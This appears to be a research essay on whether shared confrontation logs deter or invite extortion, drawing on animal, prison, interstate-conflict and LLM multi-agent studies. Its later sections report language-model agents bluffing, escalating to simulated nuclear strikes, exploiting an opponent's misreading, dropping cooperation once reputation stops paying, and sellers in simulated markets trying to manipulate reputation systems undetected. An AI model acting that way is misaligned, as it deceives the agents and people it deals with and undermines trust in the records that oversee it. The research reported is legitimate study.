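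Songbirds may also pay attention to an opponent's willingness to fight. *Eavesdropping in a territorial songbird communication network* reports preliminary results from an experiment in which territory owners could hear a simulated intruder singing against their neighbours. The owners later responded from a distance to an intruder that had signalled it was willing to escalate, but quickly approached one that had seemed unwilling. The researchers think the birds were judging the intruder's fighting ability, although it had only sung, not fought.

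#### Does an audience make animals fight more?

All of these experiments test only how bystanders respond to a fighter. Johnstone's prediction of more violence also requires fighters to benefit from that response and become more aggressive as a result.

Bai, Freeberg and colleagues (2021), in *A community context for aggression?*, played recordings of aggressive calls to wild birds at 134 sites in Florida and noted which other species gathered to watch. Tufted titmice responded more aggressively when birds of other species were present. Both titmice and Carolina chickadees were more likely to respond at all when the audience was larger and more varied.

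This is weak evidence that the birds were protecting their reputations. Bai and colleagues had expected an effect because a noisy dispute may attract predators and feels safer with more birds around. An audience of another species also seems less likely to compete for the same territory later. Bai and colleagues mention other studies in which males fought harder when a female was watching, but she might be a potential mate rather than a future opponent.

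Evidence on eavesdropping is also limited. *A nocturnal rail with a simple territorial call eavesdrops on interactions* notes that researchers have thoroughly tested relatively few bird species, so it is unclear how common the behaviour is. The animal experiments support the assumption that bystanders use records, but they don't settle whether records increase the total number of fights.

### Prisoners who don't know each other

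In *Codes of the underworld*, Gambetta argues that prisoners fight partly because they don't know how tough the others are, an idea he later tested in the laboratory. If they had reliable information about this, weaker prisoners would avoid challenging stronger ones and give in when challenged. Only evenly matched prisoners should keep fighting, since neither can tell who would win. Without that information, a weak prisoner may challenge a strong one by mistake, or resist in the hope that the challenger is weak.

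Variations in prison violence seem to fit this argument, but this evidence is observational, and the prisons also differ in other ways. Szekely and Gambetta (2020) therefore ran an experiment with 198 men, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bologna, reported in *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* They define toughness as the ability to fight and to withstand injuries before yielding, which combines strength with some resolve.

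To measure toughness without hurting anybody, the researchers used the wall sit, in which a person leans against a wall with bent knees as though sitting on a chair, which becomes painful after a while. The subjects did one wall sit for money, then another knowing that others might see their grade (A, B or C). They then played a game between a "veteran", who starts with €3, and a "rookie", who starts with €10. The veteran can leave the rookie alone or challenge him. If the rookie yields, they swap amounts. If he resists, they compete in another wall sit, and the winner gets €6 and the loser nothing.

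Some veterans saw no information about the rookie, some saw his grade from the second wall sit, and others saw that grade plus a less reliable version of his first one. The subjects chose their moves before meeting an opponent, so the researchers simulated 10,000 random pairings to estimate the outcomes.

| | No information | Second grade only | Both grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' decisions to challenge | 79% | 66% | 69% |
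| Rookies who would resist | 61% | 49% | 52% |
| Pairs where the veteran left the rookie alone | 21% | 21% | 25% |
| Pairs where the rookie yielded | 29% | 42% | 41% |
| Pairs that fought | 50% | 37% | 34% |

Information cut the number of fights by about a third. But more rookies gave up their money, even though Szekely and Gambetta had conjectured that information wouldn't make weaker people easier to exploit. The share of rookies left alone hardly changed because 88% of the subjects got a B or C for the second wall sit, and veterans usually challenged rookies with low grades.

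If each side won half of the fights, the veterans' average payoff would rise from about €5.1 to €5.9 or more, while the rookies' would stay between €4.5 and €4.8. Nearly all the savings from avoiding fights would go to the challengers. A log that shows who has paid before has a similar effect.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The fall in challenges was only just significant for the group that saw one grade (p = 0.046) and not significant for the group that saw both. Neither fall in resistance was significant. Only the rookies' toughness was visible, so the experiment can't show what happens when both sides have a record.

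#### Showing toughness and building a reputation

Other laboratory evidence is mixed. Szekely and Gambetta describe an experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a version of the Hawk–Dove game. When reliable information about players' fighting ability could spread, conflict eventually fell and a hierarchy emerged. Benard, however, found that reputation systems increased aggression because people tried to build intimidating reputations.

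These results are compatible if information about ability discourages hopeless challenges while the chance to build a reputation encourages fights. But Benard's subjects unknowingly played against simulated opponents with fixed strategies, so his experiments show how reputation affects people's choices but not what happens when all the players respond to one another.

#### Inside two Polish prisons

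Poland's communist government imprisoned the political scientist Marek Kaminski in 1985 for running an underground publishing house. In *Games prisoners do not play*, Kaminski (2021) reports that he witnessed several hundred aggressive confrontations over five months, but only one brutal fight.

Prisoners belonged to castes, and a newcomer had to pass tests of toughness to join the dominant one. In one test, the strongest prisoner in the cell challenged him to a boxing match. If he refused, he showed weakness and could expect harsher treatment. If he prepared to fight, the others told him it was just a test and praised his courage. Because his cellmates backed this explanation, the challenger could withdraw without looking weak.

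Newcomers didn't know that nobody would hurt them if they accepted, so their response showed something about their resolve. If everybody knew this, the test would stop working, because even weak newcomers would accept. Members of the dominant caste also learned never to surrender if attacked. They often shouted threats at each other but rarely fought, because each expected the other to fight back.

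A clear, widely shared record of resolve also seems to have kept the peace among the prisoners, which counts against the idea that only records of strength can reduce fighting. However, the prisoners had other ways to settle disputes, such as respected arbitrators and ritual exchanges of insults.

The one brutal fight started with a misleading signal. A political prisoner who didn't know the rules cleaned the toilet, which was usually a job for a lower caste. A young prisoner new to the cell took this as a sign of weakness and stole his shoes. The political prisoner hit him in the face, and afterwards the young man treated him with respect.

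Prisoners with a record of weakness benefited less from the lack of violence. Members of the dominant caste could steal from the caste below with impunity and demand much worse from the lowest caste. A dominant member who let a refusal from the lowest caste go unpunished lost the respect of his peers, so the threats were credible. Few fights took place because the victims had largely given up resisting.

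#### Other explanations for prison violence

Kaminski saw only two prisons, and his fellow inmates were unusually good at keeping secrets. A prison might also have both better information and fewer fights partly because officials run it well. *The Puzzle of Global Prison Order* compares Brazil and Bolivia, where officials govern prisons badly and inmates largely govern themselves, with Scandinavia, where officials govern well and inmates have less need to govern themselves.

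According to the same work, informal punishments such as ostracism require few resources but work only in small communities where people know each other's reputations. Centralised groups are more efficient at spreading information and enforcing rules in larger communities. A shared log could let a large population of agents know each other's reputations as well as cellmates do, but it wouldn't provide arbitrators or enforcement.

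### Contests without demands

In the Hawk–Dove models, two animals meet over a prize that neither owns, and neither can choose whether to meet. The models can therefore show how a record affects the chance that an encounter turns into a fight, but not whether the record prevents the encounter, as optimists hope it will.

In Johnstone's example, eavesdropping raises the chance of a fight from 25% to 43.75%. The total number of fights would stay the same if the record also prevented 43% of encounters. At v/c = 0.1, it would have to prevent 73%. A record of resistance could achieve these large reductions in the reputation models, where threateners leave known refusers alone.

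The animals in these contests also make no threats. If both choose to fight, they fight, so there is no bluffing or backing down for a record to influence. They also don't fight to avoid losing face, because an eavesdropper looks only at who got the prize.

Johnstone's eavesdroppers also remember only one result, so a hawk that lost its last fight looks the same as a dove. A log would keep a longer history. In the example, a hawk wins 69% of its encounters and a dove wins 6%, so ten entries would usually be enough to tell them apart. Eavesdroppers could then avoid most of their fights with hawks, which make up 12.5% of all encounters. But hawks would earn more if eavesdroppers always gave way to them, and might become more common. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

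Szekely and Gambetta's game comes closer to extortion, since a veteran chooses whether to demand the rookie's money. But the veteran can't back down once the rookie resists, and he can win the money by fighting. An extorter that carries out its threat gets nothing from that target, so a strong extorter has less reason to press on when a target won't pay.

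## Do states that back down face more challenges?

Governments can choose whom to challenge, unlike the animals in the Hawk–Dove models. Their disputes can therefore show whether a reputation stops standoffs from starting, as well as how it affects standoffs that have already started. Most of these disputes happen in public, and officials can look up how a rival behaved in earlier ones. (Governments also make secret concessions, which other states may never hear about.)

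### Schelling and his critics

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about deterrence during the Cold War, argued that if the United States failed to respond to a Soviet probe in one place, it would invite bolder probes elsewhere. This thesis, called the interdependence of commitments, holds that backing down in one dispute weakens a state's threats and promises in others. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) describe a strong version, in which how a state handles a territorial dispute in Asia affects how a different opponent treats that state in a dispute over a regime in Europe.

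President Truman justified fighting in Korea in 1950 partly by arguing that backing down would invite more challenges. Schelling later judged that the loss of 30,000 American lives there was "undoubtedly worth it" because it raised the Kremlin's estimate of American resolve (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016, *What American Credibility Myth?*). Scholars accepted the theory largely for its logic, before anyone had tested it much.

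Political scientists who searched the archives found little support for the idea that backing down invites more challenges. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about how the United States would act in Europe or East Asia from what it did in less important regions. Daryl Press (2005) studied how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American officials judged the Soviets during the Cold War. He found almost no sign that either group predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. Both groups looked instead at the opponent's power and its interests in the current dispute.

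Jonathan Mercer (1996) offered a psychological explanation, which is that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. A government is pleased when its rival backs down, so it attributes this to circumstances and doesn't expect the same next time. When the rival stands firm, the government blames the rival's character and expects more of the same. A state can therefore gain a reputation for resolve among its adversaries, but not for weakness. If later threateners in the running example thought this way, a target that yielded would lose only the 10 it handed over. It would have much less reason to fight, though a refusal might still scare some threateners off.

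*Doubling Down on Reputation* (Pfundstein Chamberlain, 2016) reports that between 1945 and 2007, the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to force another state to change its behaviour. Yet most such threats made since the end of the Cold War have failed. In 2003, Saddam Hussein believed that the Americans would attack Iraq and resisted anyway.

Pfundstein Chamberlain's explanation distinguishes three kinds of resolve: willingness to start military action, to bear losses once it begins, and to inflict violence on the opponent. The American record showed plenty of the first, but Saddam doubted that the United States had enough of the other two to overthrow him.

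In the running example, even an extorter known for carrying out its threats couldn't collect 30, because the target would lose only 25 by resisting.

### Whether a crisis starts and who wins it

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the critics looked in the wrong place for evidence that reputation matters. One reason is that the critics treated reputation and interests as competing explanations, although governments learn about an opponent's interests partly from its past conduct. A state that backs down shows that it cares little about the issue compared with what it would lose by fighting. Officials who draw that conclusion may then discuss it without ever mentioning the event behind it.

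Saddam, for example, believed Americans wouldn't accept casualties because of what he had seen them do over two decades. They had left Lebanon after marines were killed there in 1983, stopped short of Baghdad in 1991, pulled out of Somalia and avoided risking their troops in Kosovo.

Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, add that crisis documents are likely to leave out what everyone in the room already knows, such as an opponent's reputation.

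The second reason is the difference between general deterrence, which prevents crises from starting, and immediate deterrence, which decides who gives way once one has started. Before a crisis, a government considering a demand has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what the target did in other disputes. During the crisis, it can watch the target's negotiators and troops, so the earlier evidence counts for less.

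Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had noticed that Britain negotiated rather than fought over its former possessions, from Suez in 1956 to Rhodesia, where it abandoned 600,000 British subjects. The junta concluded that Britain wouldn't use force. Because it reasoned this way before the invasion, a historian who read only the records from the crisis itself would find no direct evidence that Britain's reputation mattered.

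Threateners may also adjust their demands to the target's reputation, which makes the effect of reputation harder to see. Suppose they demand 20 from targets with a history of yielding and 5 from targets with a history of refusing, and half of each group complies. Threats succeed equally often against both groups, but the first group loses four times as much on average.

These arguments explain how the critics could have missed an effect of reputation, but they don't show that there was one. They also make the theory harder to refute, because a lack of archival evidence no longer counts against it. The better test is whether states face more challenges after backing down.

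### Two centuries of disputes

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested this with a dataset of 2,332 militarized incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they checked whether the first had started a dispute with the second. They recorded who started each dispute because a state that has backed down may start one itself to restore its standing, and such a dispute doesn't show how other states treat it.

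Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo estimated how a state's reputation affected its risk of facing a new challenge. A state acquired a bad reputation by yielding in a dispute without using force, and a good one by fighting and achieving all its aims. The measure of reputation starts at 1 in the year after the dispute and falls by 0.1 a year to zero. They held constant the two states' military and economic capabilities, whether they were neighbours, allies, democracies or major powers, and how many disputes the target had recently been in.

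| The target's record | Its risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with no yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out challenges by the opponent it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded last year over territory | More than 15 times as high for new disputes over territory |
| Yielded last year over something else | Not significantly higher for new disputes over territory (p = 0.067) |
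| Fought and won last year, compared with no victory in ten years | About a third lower |

The first result also held in a different dataset of crises, in an analysis of only the disputes in which people died, and in a comparison of each pair of states with itself at other times. The effect is moderate, slightly larger than that of both states being democracies and smaller than those of many traditional measures of power. A change of leader didn't reduce it.

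The result for victories is weaker, and it disappears unless one controls for how many disputes the state has been in, because states that win fights also get into a lot of them. Earlier studies by Paul Huth and colleagues found that conciliatory states did worse in later dealings with the same opponent, but they often found the same for bullying states, which a simple theory of resolve wouldn't predict.

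Some of the apparent effect of yielding may have other causes. Comparing each pair of states with itself over time removes lasting differences, such as geography, but a temporarily weak government may both yield and attract challengers. The very large figure for territory may partly reflect unresolved disputes, since a claimant that wins one piece of land may return for another.

#### How much a doubling matters

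In the running example, a target should resist if conceding would bring at least 1.5 extra demands of 10 each. If a concession doubles the rate of demands at first and the effect fades in equal steps over ten years, the extra demands add up to 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1 = 5.5 years' worth of ordinary ones. Resisting is then better for a target that ordinarily faces more than 0.27 demands a year, or slightly more than one every four years. If all the later threateners are bystanders, the initial increase is only 60%, and the threshold rises to 0.45 a year.

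A great power with rivals on several continents may well face challenges that often, and so may an AI agent that deals with thousands of strangers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo similarly argue that reputation matters most to states with widespread commitments, like the United States, which can't station enough troops everywhere at once. Even so, they think that a loss of life on the scale of Korea would be an exorbitant price for it today, when the United States has no rival comparable to the Soviet Union. (They wrote this in 2016.)

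#### What the statistics measure

Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that these statistics don't measure reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define reputation as other states' perception of a state's willingness to risk war, but their data record only how earlier disputes ended. On Pfundstein Chamberlain's reading, they have shown that states that are good at winning disputes get into fewer of them. Attributing this to reputation requires assuming that all governments draw the same lesson from a given dispute, whether it was a war or a quarrel over fishing rights.

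The pattern may well reflect states' strength rather than their perceived resolve, although the measure of a bad reputation covers only states that gave in without using force, and the statistics account for differences in capabilities. Whether anyone perceived resolve matters less for a confrontation log, because the log would also record outcomes, and the practical question is whether those outcomes attract or deter threats. But if the pattern comes from strength, a weak agent would gain little protection by refusing to back down.

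#### The debate since 2015

Scholars have moved towards the view that reputation matters. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, describe a wave of new books as an important step towards consensus on this, and credit them with clarifying when reputation matters most. They also criticise the new work for offering little on the psychology of observers and for focusing too much on resolve at the expense of other kinds of reputation. Yarhi-Milo is a party to the dispute, so their assessment isn't neutral.

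The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 was a new and highly visible case. In a Cato Institute interview, political scientist Joshua Byun, who has studied the withdrawal's effects with D.G. Kim and Jiyoung Ko, discussed allies' opinions of the United States afterward. He uses survey data to argue that a state can be credible without a reputation for resolve, and emphasizes that resolve depends on the situation.

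This is evidence against the strong version of Schelling's thesis, but it is hard to compare with the dispute data because members of the public in allied countries don't decide whether to attack anyone. The withdrawal was also a mixed signal, since the United States had fought for twenty years before it left.

### Governments facing separatists

Like Selten's chain store, a government with many ethnic minorities faces a series of potential challengers. Walter argues in *Reputation and Civil War* that such governments refuse to negotiate with the first separatists to discourage the rest, and that this is why these conflicts so often become wars. On this account, Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that trying to secede would bring heavy losses.

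If the argument is right, governments should refuse concessions more often when they have more potential challengers, and minorities should rebel more often after seeing the government concede to another group. Walter found support for both predictions, but later researchers have challenged them.

Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, re-examined the first prediction. They compiled a list of 464 self-determination movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012. Walter's test covered 86 movements, drawn from a list that left out many peaceful ones, especially in rich countries.

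The two teams also disagreed about what governments had done. In the 51 cases that both covered, Walter recorded no accommodation in 59%, while Sambanis and colleagues recorded none in only 4%. For example, Walter recorded no concessions to the Nagas and Tripuris, although India gave each of them a state, in 1963 and 1972. Some of the gap arose because Sambanis and colleagues used a broader definition that included partly implemented promises. Under a stricter definition, they found no accommodation in 16% of cases. When they replaced Walter's codings for these cases with either version of their own, the number of ethnic groups no longer had a significant effect on whether governments conceded.

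The second prediction, about how other minorities react, held up better in Bormann and Savun's *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, which covers 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013. When a government granted autonomy to a group that had fought for it, other groups became more likely to start a war over territory. Among groups that had neither autonomy nor a share of power, the risk rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year and returned almost to normal within ten years. Groups that already had either didn't react.

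Concessions to groups that had not fought seem to have had no such effect. But the estimate is imprecise, and the difference between the two kinds of concession is statistically significant only by a lenient test.

In India, concessions to moderates and concessions to extremists were followed by different results. In the 1950s, Prime Minister Nehru's government accepted demands for language-based states, but only from moderates who renounced violence. More groups then made similar demands, but none organised an armed conflict. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken her rivals, and violent movements spread across the north-east. In 1989, a leader of Bodo rebels said that the government would "negotiate only with those groups that show their force".

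If agents behaved similarly, an agent could grant an ordinary request without attracting threats, so long as the log showed that nobody had threatened it. It would damage its reputation most by resisting, suffering the harm and then giving in anyway, because this would show that force works. Unlike extorters, however, separatists may be able to win what they want by fighting.

### Wars fought for reputation

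There is much better evidence that governments will make sacrifices for a reputation than that they benefit from having one. In a draft *Plan of Action for South Vietnam* (1965), the assistant secretary of defense John McNaughton weighted American aims in the war as 70% avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor, 20% keeping South Vietnam and its neighbours out of Chinese hands, and 10% helping the South Vietnamese people.

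Officials mentioned humiliation, or something similar, in many memoranda that spring and summer, according to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. One official warned that the United States would become too involved to stop short of complete success without national humiliation, and that humiliation was more likely than success. The running example doesn't capture this danger, because its target is harmed once and then the standoff ends. In a long war, each year of fighting can make giving up more damaging to a state's reputation.

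Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that concern for the Soviet Union's reputation was one of the main objections to withdrawing from Afghanistan.

According to Dafoe and colleagues, scholars agree that leaders care about reputation but disagree about whether observers draw the conclusions that leaders fear. If observers don't, leaders have sacrificed lives for no reputational benefit. Dafoe and colleagues consider it a mistake to infer from the archival studies that these fears are unfounded, because leaders who expect to lose face by backing down will tend to back down only where it does little harm. The cases that historians can observe will therefore understate the damage.

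Several statistical studies compare leaders or states expected to care more about reputation with others expected to care less. Dafoe and Caughey compared American presidents from the South, where many people grow up in a "culture of honor", with other presidents. Southern presidents were more likely to use force in disputes, and their disputes lasted longer, were deadlier and were more likely to end in victory. Dafoe also found that leaders handle conflict differently early and late in their time in office, which fits the idea that new leaders have more reason to establish a reputation.

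Todd Sechser found that states were more likely to resist a threat if the challenger was nearby, powerful or had a history of aggression, all signs that they would probably face it again. Expecting later demands gives a state more reason to resist the first one, so resistance is more likely when a fight would be most dangerous. Clare and Danilovic found that, among long-standing rivals, states that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute. Similarly, the United States responded aggressively to Cambodia's seizure of the container ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 to show that it still had resolve after losing in Vietnam.

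These comparisons support the pessimistic prediction that concern for reputation makes individual disputes harder to settle. The evidence is only moderately strong, because few presidents have come from the South and those who did differed from the others in more than their upbringing. The comparisons also can't show how many wars reputation prevented. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted how often challenges occurred, while these studies mostly looked at what happened during disputes. Nobody seems to have combined the two to estimate the total harm with and without reputations.

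### What would carry over to a log

The dispute dataset is a machine-readable log that codes each dispute's outcome, such as yielding, victory, compromise or stalemate. Scholars compiled it long after the disputes, so the governments involved had to rely on diplomats, newspapers and memory. The finding that yielding leads to more challenges, particularly from the same opponent or over the same kind of issue, depends only on these outcomes, so it should carry over best to AI agents. Bystanders reacted less strongly than the opponent did, perhaps partly because they knew less about what had happened. A shared log would give them the same information.

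A log might also make each concession more damaging. Dafoe and colleagues cite Barry O'Neill's argument that a humiliation does much less harm if the people who saw it don't know whether anyone else did. Every reader of an open log knows that all the others can read the same entry. The bias Mercer describes could instead protect those who yield, but it depends on observers being pleased when a rival retreats. An agent that only counted retreats wouldn't have that bias.

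Other findings depend on how ambiguous past outcomes were. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo coded a reputation only for states that had given in without fighting or had fought and won, because observers could interpret other outcomes either way. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War in 1973 but gained politically, partly because it had shown resolve by attacking a stronger opponent. A log that listed only winners and losers would record the war only as a defeat.

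Ambiguity also makes it easier for leaders to back down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo advise presidents to look completely resolved when backing down would be too damaging, and to leave room for retreat in their statements when they are less committed. An agent could do the same only if the log allowed it to include an explanation and readers took that explanation into account.

Readers also need to agree on when resolve is at stake. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, which both Japan and China claim. If no other country thinks the American promise to defend Japan covers the islands, the United States would lose little reputation by failing to defend them. Similarly, if a log shows that an agent ignored a message, readers could think the agent defied a threat or that it never regarded the message as one.

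In 2013, the United States threatened to punish Syria for using chemical weapons, then didn't attack, and the Syrian government agreed to dismantle its chemical weapons programme. This could be read as the United States backing down or as Syria yielding. If a log had only one field for the outcome, whoever filled it in would have to choose between the two, and the next opponent to read it would see the United States either as a state that bluffs or as one whose threats work.

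## What do AI agents do when they can see each other's history?

Governments have never had a shared log of their disputes, but researchers can easily give one to AI agents. Several recent experiments let agents see how others behaved in the past. These agents run on language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions and explain their choices. The experimenter describes a game and the opponent's past moves, and the model replies with its own move.

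Most of these experiments are about sharing, so no agent makes a threat and the records show which agents were generous. The closest thing to a standoff is a set of simulated nuclear crises.

### Records of generosity

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reputation system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and scores the partner from −1 to 1. It can share this assessment as gossip, and it decides whether to stay in contact with the partner. The language model makes all these judgements without a scoring formula.

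Researchers tested RepuNet, a reputation system for AI agents, in three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. In the other two games, agents contributed to a shared resource or trusted another agent with an investment. Cooperation broke down in all three games without RepuNet and lasted with it. Agents with good reputations formed stable clusters and cut off those that exploited others.

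The agents also preferred to pass on praise rather than criticism, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. If agents were equally reluctant to report bad conduct in a confrontation log, extorters would have records that looked better than their conduct.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, object that the RepuNet experiments included altruistic agents from the start. They instructed each of their agents to pursue only its own long-term gain. In their main test, a donor can accept a loss to give a stranger a larger gain. The two never meet again, and the donor is the recipient in its next encounter, so it can recover its loss only if other agents have heard that it was generous. After each encounter, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, such as praise.

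Zhu and colleagues prove that selfish agents can sustain giving if the game has no known end and each agent values the next round, relative to the present one, by at least the cost of a donation divided by its benefit to the recipient. A donation that costs 5 and is worth 10 to the recipient therefore requires a weight of at least one half. But giving nothing is also stable, whatever the messages say. A record of resistance has the same two weaknesses. It loses its value before a standoff that agents know is the last, and it works only if readers agree on what a refusal implies.

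Eight models played donation games, a longer game with changing conditions and a simulated market. Public gossip consistently increased cooperation. The agents identified persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them, and they checked gossip against their own experience, so false messages did limited damage. Models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated when a good reputation would benefit them and held back otherwise, while ordinary chat models often gave even when they had nothing to gain. Simple good-or-bad marks didn't fully replace written messages, which suggests that a public record of standoffs would be more useful if it included explanations as well as outcomes.

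#### How much reputation helps

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. Its six models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model that behaved quite differently from the newer ones. The models played four games in every possible combination, three times each, making more than 50,000 decisions. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

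In the reputation versions, players changed partners every round and could see the results of their new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, so games averaged five rounds. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defected to 100% if everyone cooperated.

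| Arrangement | Gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One round, no record | 7% |
| New partners, fuller record | 23% |
| New partners, record of the partner's own rounds | 32% |
| Same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Records of past conduct helped, but much less than the alternatives. The fuller record did no better than the simpler one, though the difference may be chance because both figures have margins of error of 10 points or more. In theory, the fuller record can support complete cooperation among rational players, but universal defection is also stable, and the models ended up closer to that.

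The models don't seem to have carefully worked out what a reputation was worth. A good record should be less valuable when the expected future is shorter, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma under the reputation system, the models cooperated more in that case. They also cooperated more when they were shown fewer past rounds. Under the reputation system, 58% of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions.

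Zhu and colleagues got more encouraging results, perhaps because their agents could read judgements as well as moves. The games and models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Why generosity says little about threats

An agent with a record of giving attracts help in a donation game, but a similar record in a log of standoffs attracts demands. A system that rewards generosity in donation games could therefore expose the same agents to extortion in standoffs.

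The sharing games also have no equivalent of carrying out a threat. A player can refuse to help a defector, but refusing usually saves it money, while a threatener in the running example loses 15 by following through. So these experiments can't show whether an agent would accept losses to protect a reputation for carrying out its threats.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and found some direct evidence that sharing and bargaining are separate. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but models that cooperated about 70% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand less than others when bargaining. A model's generosity therefore may not predict how it would respond to a threat.

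Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. This might suggest that models exploit generous partners, but partners had no history only in the first round, so the models may have become less cooperative as the game went on. They defected much more often against defectors, 80% to 100% of the time.

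### Do models protect their own records?

Affonso's games give some evidence on whether models value a good record for its own sake or only while it is useful. In the ten-round games, each model had the full history of play and the number of rounds. In theory, a selfish player defects in the last round because nobody can punish it afterward.

- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth.
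- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time at first and still did so 57% of the time in the last round. People usually manage 10% to 20%.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

Gemini 3 Pro behaved roughly like an uncommitted player in Kreps and Wilson's model, who imitates a committed player until the reputation stops being useful. The Gemini 3 models wrote about "trust" and "reputation" through the ninth round, then switched to words like "strategic" and "defect" in the tenth. If they treated threats the same way, they would refuse to pay while others could still read about it, and pay in the last standoff.

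Affonso can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 values cooperation even when it brings no reward or doesn't work backwards from the end of the game. The difference matters for deterrence because a target that refuses on principle to give in is still dangerous to threaten in its last standoff.

Models may also look for weaknesses in a reputation system. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which sellers run by language models showed an intention to manipulate their reputations without being told to. They concentrated on weaknesses involving timing, where they had the least to fear from detection and could best predict how long cheating would stay profitable. A confrontation log that took a day to update would have such a weakness, because an agent could back down from several threats before the log showed any of them.

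### Simulated nuclear crises

The studies closest to extortion put models in charge of rival states. Payne cites two from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts. Those models are now old, and such studies mostly used single decisions or simplified games, which gave models little chance to develop a reputation.

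In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play longer crises between two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, which could be a bluff, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

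Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns, and serious deceptions stayed visible for longer. Each model therefore had a record of the other, but it covered only one opponent in one game, and no third party read it.

#### How the models read restraint and resolve

In games without a deadline, opponents treated GPT-5.2's restraint as an opportunity. GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. The other models believed these statements, rating its resolve "highly credible" more often than any other model's, and escalated because they expected no serious response. GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models.

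They also took past firmness as a sign of resolve. Because Claude had accepted major losses over the disputed territory, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude really regarded it as vital. According to Payne, the few successful nuclear threats came from models that had already followed through on earlier ones.

Most threats failed. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. This fell to 18% after actions that used nuclear weapons or went further. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The most accommodating choice they made was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they did 6.9% of the time.

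A record of restraint predicted behavior poorly when the situation changed. GPT-5.2 won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of them, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a recent nuclear threat suggested its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities with nuclear weapons and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's history of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. That history came from situations in which GPT-5.2 could wait, but the other models relied on it when waiting meant certain defeat for GPT-5.2.

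The models didn't always use the record well, even when the pattern was stable. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than announced. Its opponents could see this but didn't adjust.

Accidents made the record less reliable. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than intended, and only the model that took the action knew when this had happened. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent probably now thought Gemini was more reckless than it was, and decided to take advantage of that. Similarly, a software fault that set off a threatened attack could give an AI agent a reputation for carrying out threats.

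#### Fighting for an audience that didn't exist

In a game against itself, Claude argued that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." It then chose to launch several nuclear strikes. The prediction that public records would escalate conflict rests on this reasoning.

However, Payne's instructions had already given Claude this conclusion by telling the declining power that backing down would trigger challenges around the world. Four of the seven scenarios included similar warnings, and every game without a deadline used one of those four. The other three made defeat catastrophic in different ways, such as the overthrow of the government. The games show that models will act on a warning about appearing weak, but not that a model would infer the danger from a log alone.

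The scoring also favoured aggression. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 would have lost territory through its restraint even against an opponent that couldn't see its history. In the running example, by contrast, the threatener gains nothing from that target by following through.

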